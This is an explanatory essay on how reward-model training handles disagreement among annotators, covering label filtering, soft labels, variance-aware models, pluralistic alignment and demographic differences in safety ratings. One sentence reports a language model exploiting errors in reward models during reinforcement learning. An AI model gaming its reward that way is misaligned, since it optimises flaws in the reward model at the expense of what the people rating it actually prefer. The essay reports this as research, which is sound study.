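In HelpSteer2-Preference, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the closest three labels and dropped pairs with a large spread, and to 0.878 after they excluded the zeros. They take the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

But discarding minority labels would raise agreement even if the labels were worthless. Suppose five people choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three of them must match, so if the team keeps three matching labels for each pair of responses, agreement will be perfect and kappa will go from 0 to 1.

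NVIDIA's scale has six options, so the effect is slightly weaker. Suppose three people pick from the six at random. Only a quarter of such pairs pass the filter, and in these all three labels favour the same response. Two labels on the same surviving pair then differ by an average of 4/3 when squared, compared with 28/3 for two labels from anywhere in the filtered data. Kappa is therefore 1 − (4/3) / (28/3), or 0.86. With five random labels per pair, over 90% of the pairs survive and kappa is about 0.9. (If −1 and 1 count as neighbours because there is no 0 between them, the two figures are 0.77 and a little over 0.8.)

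Under NVIDIA's rules, no training pair can have three kept labels that disagree about which response is better. The only such sets with all labels within 2 points of each other are −1, −1, 1 and −1, 1, 1, and both round to 0, so the filter removes them. The final kappa of 0.878 therefore measures only how much annotators differed about the size of a preference.

The raw kappa of 0.489 is still well above chance, and it is the figure to cite for how well NVIDIA's annotators agreed. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying labels and disputed pairs. Recruitment and quality control may well have helped, but a kappa calculated after the removal can't show by how much.

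### The case for filtering

Filtering can remove annotators' mistakes. On a graded scale, a single mistake can distort the average even when it can't change which response wins. If four people choose −2 and a fifth chooses 3 because she mixed up the responses, the average is −1, or "slightly better". Deleting her label restores the average to −2.

Labels on close pairs are also unreliable if the developer wants to know what most people prefer. When 90% of people prefer one response, the majority of a five-person panel agrees with them 99% of the time. When only 60% do, the panel's majority agrees with them 68% of the time, so almost a third of these pairs go into training with the wrong label. Even the correct labels teach the reward model little about quality, because the two responses are nearly equally popular.

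Results from HelpSteer2 suggest that careful labelling improves reward models, but they can't be credited to the filter, because the datasets compared also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets and tested them on RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. In the category that compares good responses with great ones, a model trained on HelpSteer2 chose correctly 80.3% of the time. Models trained in the same way on two older datasets, HelpSteer and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, chose correctly 59.7% and 54.6% of the time.

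Discarding minority labels has a drawback even when those labels were unreliable. Users will keep asking questions like the one about necklaces, and the reward model will have to score the answers. If it was trained only on clear wins for detailed responses, it may score the long answer much higher, because its training data contained no sign that the two were close.

### Experiments on filtering preference pairs

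Testing whether filtering helps requires training models with and without it. NVIDIA's filters use disagreement between people, but the experiments below all use a model to identify unclear pairs, partly because collecting enough human labels is expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that it can take 97 labels on a single pair to estimate how people split to within 10 percentage points.

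Lin and colleagues used HH-RLHF, which records one label per pair of responses. Training on a single label treats a preference held by 60% of people as if everyone held it, and the error shrinks as the true share approaches 100%. They therefore wanted to drop the pairs with shares near 50%. To find them, they trained a reward model on all the data and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a new reward model on those, and used it to train a language model. As a control, they repeated this training with random subsets. GPT-4 then compared the language models' answers to 512 prompts with the preferred responses in the dataset.

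| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, best random subset | Win rate, best subset with large score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The filtered subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points, more than chance would usually produce with 512 prompts. The researchers tried several subset sizes and the table shows the best result for each method, so all the subset figures are somewhat inflated. The best filtered subsets contained 40% to 60% of the pairs. Lin and colleagues consider 50% to 60% the best trade-off, and suggest that stricter filtering teaches the reward model an oversimplified preference.

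The reward models trained on filtered data were about as accurate on held-out pairs as those trained on random subsets, but they were more confident. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they gave to the preferred response, was higher. This may help in training the language model, since larger score differences give it a stronger signal, but it also means the reward model scores one response further above the other where people are divided.

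In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) filtered five public datasets for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They checked the recorded preferences against an existing reward model, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of them in four of the datasets. Their first recipe removed every pair on which the reward model disagreed, as well as pairs with a poor or very easy prompt or a low-scoring preferred response.

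Filtering left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2 across 14 benchmarks with the filtered data and 54.0 with TuluDPO, but did worse on code and on following instructions. The filter had changed the mix of tasks. Prompts asking for information fell from 48.6% of TuluDPO to 28.5% of the filtered dataset, and reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%.

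The researchers then restored 17,000 maths and code pairs and 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, some with prompts of only average quality. The average score rose to 56.0. The final dataset, UltraMix, beat TuluDPO on all eight models they tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

UltraMix draws on all five datasets, so part of its lead over TuluDPO may come from the added data. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, maths, code and instructions with checkable answers, so they don't measure the filter's effect on preferences about style. Still, the failed first recipe shows that a filter can remove one kind of task much more than another, so a team should compare the pairs it drops with the ones it keeps before training.

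Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that the training method is at fault. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rated the responses, and called a pair difficult if the two ratings were close. DPO produced worse models from difficult pairs than from easy ones, probably because training a model to favor one of two nearly identical responses can make both less probable.

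Their alternative, MixDPO, first uses DPO on the easy pairs, then trains the model to imitate the preferred response in each of the 7,387 difficult pairs, whose ratings are less than half a point apart. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers, Llama 3 8B trained with MixDPO won 14.4% of comparisons after adjustment for length, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for an earlier method that discards difficult pairs. Stopping after the easy pairs also gave worse results than the full method.

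The advantage is less consistent than the paper claims. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, MixDPO scored 16.6% and ordinary DPO 20.4%. When the researchers also counted pairs with somewhat larger rating gaps as difficult, MixDPO's AlpacaEval result fell to 6.5% and then 3.8%, below ordinary DPO. The experiment suggests that close pairs contain responses worth copying, but it doesn't test whether the minority's preference is worth learning, because imitation ignores the losing response.

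A team can also keep every pair and adjust how strongly each one affects training. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) estimates a scale for each prompt that controls how sharply training penalises a model for missing the recorded preference. On 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, with a reward model as the judge, their best version of Llama 3.1 8B won 65.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the same method with one fixed scale won 56.6%. The scale comes from the errors of auxiliary models, and the paper doesn't claim that it measures uncertainty among annotators. NVIDIA had also already filtered the training data, so it contained few of the most disputed pairs.

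These results support dropping or reweighting pairs that a model can't easily separate, but not necessarily pairs that divide people, because the two groups can be quite different. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Lin and colleagues' filter would keep many of these disputed pairs, since its only criterion is a large gap between scores. Conversely, a reward model may score two responses similarly because it misses an error that every annotator noticed.

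A direct test would use a dataset with several labels per pair. One group of reward models would train on all the pairs, a second would train without the pairs annotators disagreed on, and a third would train on a random subset the same size as the second group's dataset.

### Testing on filtered data

Even that experiment would fail if its test set left out disputed pairs. NVIDIA took the 352 validation pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference from the same filtered data as its training pairs, so the kept labels for each pair all favour the same response. How a reward model handles disputed pairs therefore doesn't affect its score on this validation set.

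Suppose two reward models give identical scores on the 880 pairs in the invented batch that were unanimous or split four to one. On the 120 close pairs, 60% of people prefer the majority's response. The first model gives that response a 60% chance of winning, and the second gives it 95%. The models look the same if the team drops the close pairs from the test set, or if it keeps them with only the majority label, because both models always choose the majority's response. The difference appears only when the team compares the models' probabilities with the full set of labels. Total variation, the measure from the section on repeated labels, would be 0 for the first model and 0.35 for the second.

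Public benchmarks have a similar limitation. RewardBench marks one response to each prompt as correct, and AlpacaEval uses a single language model as its judge. A high score on either doesn't rule out a reward model that overrides the preferences of a large minority of users.

The team should therefore set aside its test pairs, with all their labels, before it filters anything. A random sample of 100 pairs from the invented batch would include only about 12 close ones, so it is better to sample unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two pairs separately and report a result for each. To measure how people split on close pairs, the team could collect 20 new labels on each of 50 such pairs, or 1,000 in all. It should estimate the split from the new labels alone, because some of the first votes were close only by chance.

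## Training on the minority labels as well

A team that stored every label can also train on the 520 minority labels that remain in the invented batch after the rewrite. The two easiest methods need no extra annotation and hardly any new code. The harder ones change what the reward model predicts or what the language model is trained to optimize.

### Every label as its own example

The team puts each pair into the training data five times, once with each annotator's label. If k of n annotators chose response A, Bradley-Terry training minimises

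loss = −k ln s(d) − (n − k) ln(1 − s(d))

Here d is A's score minus B's, and s(d) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to A. The slope of this loss is n × s(d) − k, so training stops pulling on the two scores when s(d) = k/n. Solving for the gap gives

d = ln(k / (n − k))

The gap therefore settles at ln 1.5, or 0.405, for a three-to-two split and at ln 4, or 1.386, for a four-to-one split. With only the majority label, the slope is s(d) − 1, which never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

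Unanimous pairs have the same problem even when the team keeps every label. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each response. A five-to-zero vote then becomes six to one, which gives a gap of ln 6, or about 1.79.

### Soft labels

A soft label stores the share of annotators who chose A, p = k/n, and the pair goes into training once:

loss = −p ln s(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s(d))

This is the previous loss divided by n, so the best gap for each pair is the same. Training takes less compute because the reward model processes each pair once instead of five times. Soft labels also give every pair equal weight, whereas with separate examples a pair with five labels has more influence than a pair with three. Separate examples would therefore give disputed pairs more weight in HelpSteer2, where the team bought extra labels when the first scores were far apart.

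*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, a 2026 survey of social choice methods for AI, notes that soft labels have improved predictions in several settings. The evidence is mixed for reward models. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on soft and majority labels and tested them on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

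| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better than majority labels in three of the four comparisons. They did worse on RewardBench with MultiPref data, by 4.2 points. On PPE-P, both models trained on majority labels had worse Brier scores than a constant guess of 50%, which means they were too confident. Soft labels reduced the overconfidence, but with HelpSteer3 data they didn't remove it.

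### Why a kept label can still vanish

A reward model that puts the necklace pair at 60% has preserved the split, but the chatbot may not. Developers usually train the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. In the best solution to this problem, each response's probability is proportional to

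starting probability × e^(score / β)

If the two necklace answers start out equally likely, the long one becomes e^(d/β) times as likely as the short one. With β = 0.1 and a gap d of 0.405, that ratio is e^4.05, or about 58. The chatbot then gives the long answer 98% of the time, although two in five annotators preferred the short one.

Substituting the best gap simplifies the ratio to (k / (n − k))^(1/β). With β = 0.1, training raises the annotators' odds to the tenth power, so a 51/49 split becomes about 60/40 and a four-to-one split becomes about a million to one. DPO with the same β has the same optimum.

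The calculation shows why soft labels alone don't make a chatbot reflect a split, though 58 isn't a forecast, because real training rarely reaches the optimum and a chatbot chooses among far more than two answers. Setting β to 1 would reproduce the 60/40 split, but β applies to every pair, so if one annotator in five missed a factual error, the chatbot would still make that error a fifth of the time.

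### Pooled labels behave like a Borda count

When there are more than two responses, keeping minority labels can change which one scores highest. Suppose the five annotators also see a third answer to the necklace question, written as a rhyme. Three rank the answers long, short, rhyme, and the other two rank them short, rhyme, long.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Long against short | 3 to 2 |
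| Long against rhyme | 3 to 2 |
| Short against rhyme | 5 to 0 |

The long answer wins both of its comparisons, and a reward model trained on the three majority labels would score it highest. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all fifteen labels scores the short answer highest, about 0.31 above the long one, because each answer has only one score to fit all its comparisons, and the unanimous win over the rhyme raises the short answer's score a lot.

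Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. Under their assumptions, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes a response wins against the others. In the example, the short answer averages 70% (40% and 100%), the long one 60% and the rhyme 20%.

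As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, an option that beats every other option head to head can therefore lose a Borda count. The outcome also depends on which alternatives the team includes. For example, the long answer wins if the team leaves out the rhyme.

Annotators can exploit this. If the three who prefer the long answer falsely rank the rhyme above the short answer, the short answer's average drops to 40% and the long answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive to misreport from existing results on voting.

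Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points, but 80% of users' comparisons favour leaving the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to each person's ratings would instead learn the average benefit. This requires ratings that mean the same thing from person to person, which is hard to achieve.

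The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a model that can give any response any score. Reward models don't meet these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endlessly many responses and keeps changing as developers collect data. The Borda count is therefore best understood as what pooled training tends toward rather than as a prediction for a particular pair.

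### Predicting a mean and a variance

A small gap between two scores has two possible meanings. Annotators may hardly care which response wins, or they may care a great deal and disagree. To tell these apart, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. In the simplest version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

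P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises −ln P for the recorded labels.

Zhang and colleagues changed the training so that it also uses ties and strength of preference. Their model treats a difference in reward between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It allows the two rewards to be correlated, because annotators tend to judge similar responses similarly. Training then minimises the KL divergence between the annotators' labels and the predicted ones:

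loss = sum over labels c of q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

Here q_c is the share of annotators who chose label c and p_c is the predicted share. Strength of preference is very informative about the variance. For the pair in each of the two rows below, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B with 60% probability.

| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
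|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 30% | 37% | 19% | 4% |
| 4 | 45% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 26% |

Most people in the first row have no strong preference. In the second row, 71% have a significant preference, but they disagree about which response is better. Both cases look the same if only a three-to-two vote is recorded.

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested each on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. They measured how often the model gave the higher score to the response an annotator chose. They counted minority labels too, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. They also measured how well each model detected disputed pairs, on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. For this they used AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores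 0.5. They treated a smaller score gap as a sign of dispute for Bradley-Terry models, and added larger standard deviations as a sign for mean-variance models.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
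| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Training a Bradley-Terry model on every label didn't help it find disputed pairs. On MultiPref, its AUROC was 0.438, slightly below chance. If 11% of the test pairs were strongly disputed, as in the full dataset, the standard error is about 0.04, so the shortfall may be luck. Keeping all the labels made the model less confident, but on agreed pairs too, where the average probability for the favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

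The new mean-variance model reached 0.615 on MultiPref with no loss of accuracy (0.664). This is an improvement, but the model would still rank a disputed pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order 38% of the time. It could help a team choose which pairs should get extra labels, but it isn't reliable enough for deciding which to delete.

### Variance-aware models in 2026

Fang and colleagues examine a weakness in the mean-variance formula. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so plain A-or-B labels can't determine the size of either. (Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries for ties and slight preferences would rule out this doubling.) Fang and colleagues' plain model also predicted means and standard deviations that were strongly correlated, which makes it hard to interpret the standard deviation as disagreement.

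Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two "anchor" labels per response, indicating whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. They prove that two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of the judged quality. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, 84% of judgments put a response above the lower one, and 50% put it above the upper one. On a normal curve, the lower threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the upper threshold is at the mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If 98% of judgments had put the response above the lower threshold and the 50% had stayed the same, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

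With anchor labels from a DeepSeek language model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% to 80.4% for models trained on MultiPref and from 78.7% to 83.8% for models trained on HelpSteer3. On PPE-P, however, the MultiPref model with anchor labels scored 58.2%, while plain Bradley-Terry with soft labels scored 59.3%.

The anchor labels may have helped simply because they come from a strong judge. The other models in the comparison didn't receive them, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of estimating variance from the benefit of extra supervision. Each anchor was a single score from a language model or another reward model, not a panel of people, so the estimated variance may partly reflect how hard that score was to predict.

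Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of several responses, with a larger reward model as the final judge. Choosing by a low quantile of the predicted distribution worked better than choosing by a higher one. At the 10% quantile, for example, a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −1.56, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.14. This favours answers that few people dislike. In reinforcement learning, the language model soon learned to exploit errors in the models trained on majority labels and in the plain mean-variance models, while the anchored models remained stable. But the final judge also gives one score per response, so we can't tell from these tests whether people in the minority were better served.

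A mean and a variance can also misdescribe the disagreement. If half the annotators give a refusal 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal distribution with those values puts 38% of scores between 2 and 4, though no annotator gave a score in that range. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form separate clusters like these, and proposes a reward model whose predicted distribution can have several peaks. On HelpSteer2, the model predicted several peaks more often when annotators disagreed more strongly. Clustered scores may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' model of the five separate scores detected disputes better than their mean-variance model on that dataset.

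### Modelling individual annotators

None of the methods so far uses the annotator codes. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained models to predict each annotator's labels separately. They point out that a majority vote can make the labels inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. If most of one panel finds a phrase offensive and most of another doesn't, two posts with the same phrase get opposite labels.

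They compared three designs, all built on the language model BERT. One trains a complete model for each annotator, which quickly becomes expensive. Another has a single model with one output per annotator. The third, which they favour, shares the layers that read the text but gives each annotator a small classifier of her own. In the last two designs, the loss is summed over the labels that exist, so annotators don't have to label everything:

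loss = sum over existing labels of the error in predicting annotator j's label for item i

They tested the designs on hate speech, using 27,665 posts and 18 annotators, and on six emotions in Reddit posts labelled by 82 people. Across the seven tasks, the shared design performed as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement among its predicted annotators also matched real disagreement better than traditional uncertainty estimates did.

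The main test combined the predictions by majority vote and compared them with the real majority label. It therefore shows that keeping minority labels can help a model predict what the majority thinks, but not that the final output serves people outside the majority.

Individual models also need many labels per person. The hate-speech annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, while 50 annotators in the invented batch would have labelled 100 pairs each. Grouping similar annotators reduces the problem. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and trains on the clusters. It reports better results than both majority labels and individual models, with less training than one model per annotator requires.

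*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids annotator codes by training an ensemble of reward models on soft labels. The aim is for 60% of the models to prefer the long necklace answer if 60% of annotators do. Suitable data was hard to find because the method needs at least two judgments per response. One dataset had a single annotator for most comparisons, and in another the "annotators" were reward models.

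### Protecting the worst-served group

Even a perfect model of each group leaves open what the chatbot should do when the groups disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first prove that a single reward model can't adequately represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They then learn several reward models with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which Dawid and Skene also used. Here it alternates between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and fitting a reward model to each group. Finally, they train the language model to maximise

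(lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL divergence

Suppose 60% of users value the long necklace answer at 1 and the short one at 0, while the other 40% value them the other way round. A compromise, such as a quick verdict with a few reasons, is worth 0.55 to everyone. Maximising the average selects the long answer, which is worth 0.6 on average but nothing to the second group. If we ignore the KL penalty, the max-min objective selects the compromise. If there were no compromise, a model trained on that objective would give the long and short answers half the time each.

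*MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective amounts to the more common method of maximising a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights chosen to make the best achievable result as low as possible. The size of each group therefore doesn't matter, which protects a minority but could equally protect a few careless annotators whom the algorithm misclassified as a group.

Rewards are also hard to compare across groups, because Bradley-Terry labels determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards fits its labels equally well, but it can change which group counts as worst served. The team has to choose a common zero point and scale for the groups, since the preference labels don't determine them. Chakraborty and colleagues report good results with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, both much smaller than today's leading models.

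### An experiment on handling disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared several of the options directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated toxicity, among other things, on a five-point scale. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 prompt-response pairs, or about three per pair.

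The researchers turned the ratings into training data in five ways and used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in toxicity score after fine-tuning.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
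| Most common rating, ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One participant's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress it.

The amount of data is a simpler explanation for part of the result. Participants disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses, so requiring full agreement left only about 260 responses to train on, while the model trained on every rating had all 5,475 ratings.

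Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, since both produce one rating for each of the 1,761 responses, and averaging still did much better. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either. With three people and five options, there is often no majority. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, majority voting picks one at random, while averaging uses all three and gives 3 when rounded. That would also explain why majority voting was barely better than using one person's rating. The problem should be smaller for preference pairs, since five annotators choosing between two responses can't tie.

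The outcome measure is also narrow. Less toxic text may not suit people in the minority, and participants didn't judge the fine-tuned models. To check GPT-4o-mini's scores, two experts rated 50 responses for toxicity and emotional awareness, and agreed with it 85% of the time. All seven models lacked the usual safety training, so their toxicity had more room to fall than that of most commercial chatbots. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that both countries are Western and wealthy, and that the sample had too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities.

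### Objections to keeping minority labels

One objection is that five labels per pair cost five times as much as one. But a team that has already bought them to check its rubric can train on them at no extra labelling cost. A team that hasn't can avoid much of the expense by asking one randomly chosen annotator about each pair. On pairs like the necklace one, 60% of the labels will then favour the long answer, and the expected loss is the same as with soft labels. The reward model can learn the split by averaging over similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that finding disputed pairs with a model that predicts variance is cheaper than collecting several labels for every pair, but someone still has to collect several labels for enough pairs to train and test that model.

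Another objection is that variance can come from annotators' mistakes. If annotators often slip on long mathematical answers because they are tiring to check, a mean-variance model will learn that such answers are divisive. A developer who then penalises variance will steer the chatbot away from long mathematical answers, although nobody dislikes them. No loss function in this section can distinguish slips from considered views. The team has to use repeat annotations and stated reasons to remove what errors it can before training, and check the predicted variance on pairs where it already knows why annotators disagreed.

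The hardest objection is that a deployed chatbot must still give one answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe three ways a model can handle disagreement. It can cover the range of views people hold, follow a perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. For the necklace question, it could give a quick verdict followed by the main considerations, or remember that this user likes short answers. Matching the population would mean giving a short answer to a random 40% of users, many of whom would have preferred the long one.

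Wu and Bodhwani also warn that matching overall shares can hide large errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose A, a model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall 50/50 split.

A chatbot can't both comply with a dangerous request and refuse it, and a company applying a content policy may want the same decision every time. In cases like these, minority labels may not change the answer, but they still let the developer estimate how many people would have preferred the other answer.

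## Whose judgments are lost when the majority decides

When a chatbot gives everyone the majority's answer, what the minority loses depends on why they dissented. Suppose four of five annotators call a response safe and the fifth calls it unsafe. She might have any of these reasons:

- She knows more. The response gives a painkiller dose for a toddler, and she is a nurse who sees that it is too high.
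- The content affects her. The response is a joke about deaf people, and she is the only deaf person on the panel.
- Her values differ. The response explains how to bet on a football match, and she thinks gambling is wrong.

The vote is four to one for "safe" in each case. A dosage table can show whether the nurse is right, and if she is, it doesn't matter how many people outvoted her. There is no such reference for whether the joke is harmful, but asking more deaf people would help. The woman who objects to gambling knows nothing about the response that the others don't, so what matters is how many users share her view.

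Small groups almost never win a majority vote. If 5% of annotators belong to a group, a random panel of five includes at least one of them 23% of the time, but the group's members form the majority on only about one item in 860.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a safety expert label each chatbot conversation and five more experts verify the label. In 30% of the conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority of the crowd chose "safe". The reverse happened in 4%. These experts also define the company's rating guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect their knowledge of the policy rather than of what is dangerous.

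### Differences between groups

Comparing groups requires far more than five labels per item. The 123 DICES annotators all lived in the United States, and each rated every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of them for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast, which left between 13 and 25 people in each of five ethnic groups. They then compared agreement within each group, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine annotators had the highest reliability score, while White annotators were the most likely to choose their group's most common label.

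Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, compared the ratings themselves. For their dataset, DIVE, 637 people judged 1,000 AI-generated images along with the prompts used to generate them. The researchers recruited equally from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and each image received about 32 ratings. Raters scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows how often a random member of one group gave a higher score than a random member of another, where 50% means no difference.

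| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters above White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Gen Z above Gen X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All these differences were statistically significant, but with 32,000 ratings even a tiny difference can be significant. The gaps were smaller for harm to others, so the groups differed more in their own reactions than in how they expected other people to react.

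Small average gaps between groups can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety checks by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have passed. But each ethnic group had only about six raters per image, so the repeated draws picked nearly the same people each time. Any six raters chosen at random would also flag some images that others pass, so ethnicity can't explain all 24 to 28.

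Raters trained in the safety policy also missed many of the bias problems that the diverse raters saw. Training therefore doesn't replace the judgment of the people an image depicts, although Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds and couldn't separate the effect of background from that of training. They also chose images that had divided the trained raters, so disagreement in DIVE is higher than it would be for ordinary images.

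Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such differences in DICES in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They fitted simple rules to each annotator's labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". Some annotators marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others thought that deflecting a harmful remark wasn't enough, a case the policy left open.

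Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. They don't claim that demographic identity caused these differences, and they warn against using the rules to predict what an individual will think.

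### Why a person's group is a poor guide to her label

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helps predict their labels. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for each member. Their first model had a separate output for each of 5,002 annotators, who had labelled comments as toxic or not. They then added a layer for each demographic group. As a control, they assigned annotators at random to groups of the same sizes.

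The model did no better with real groups than with random ones. For women, its macro F1 (an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. But the model had already learned from each person's own labels, so the experiment shows only that knowing the person's group adds little to those labels.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, addressed that objection by also testing on annotators the model had never seen. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including the DICES safety labels. Age, gender, race and education hardly improved predictions for new annotators. These attributes did improve predictions for annotators seen in training, but mostly for those with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use to identify them.

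*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these results with the group differences in DICES and DIVE. It found that any single demographic attribute was associated with at most 1.7% of the variation in labels on the same item in DICES, and at most 6.2% across the three datasets it examined. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

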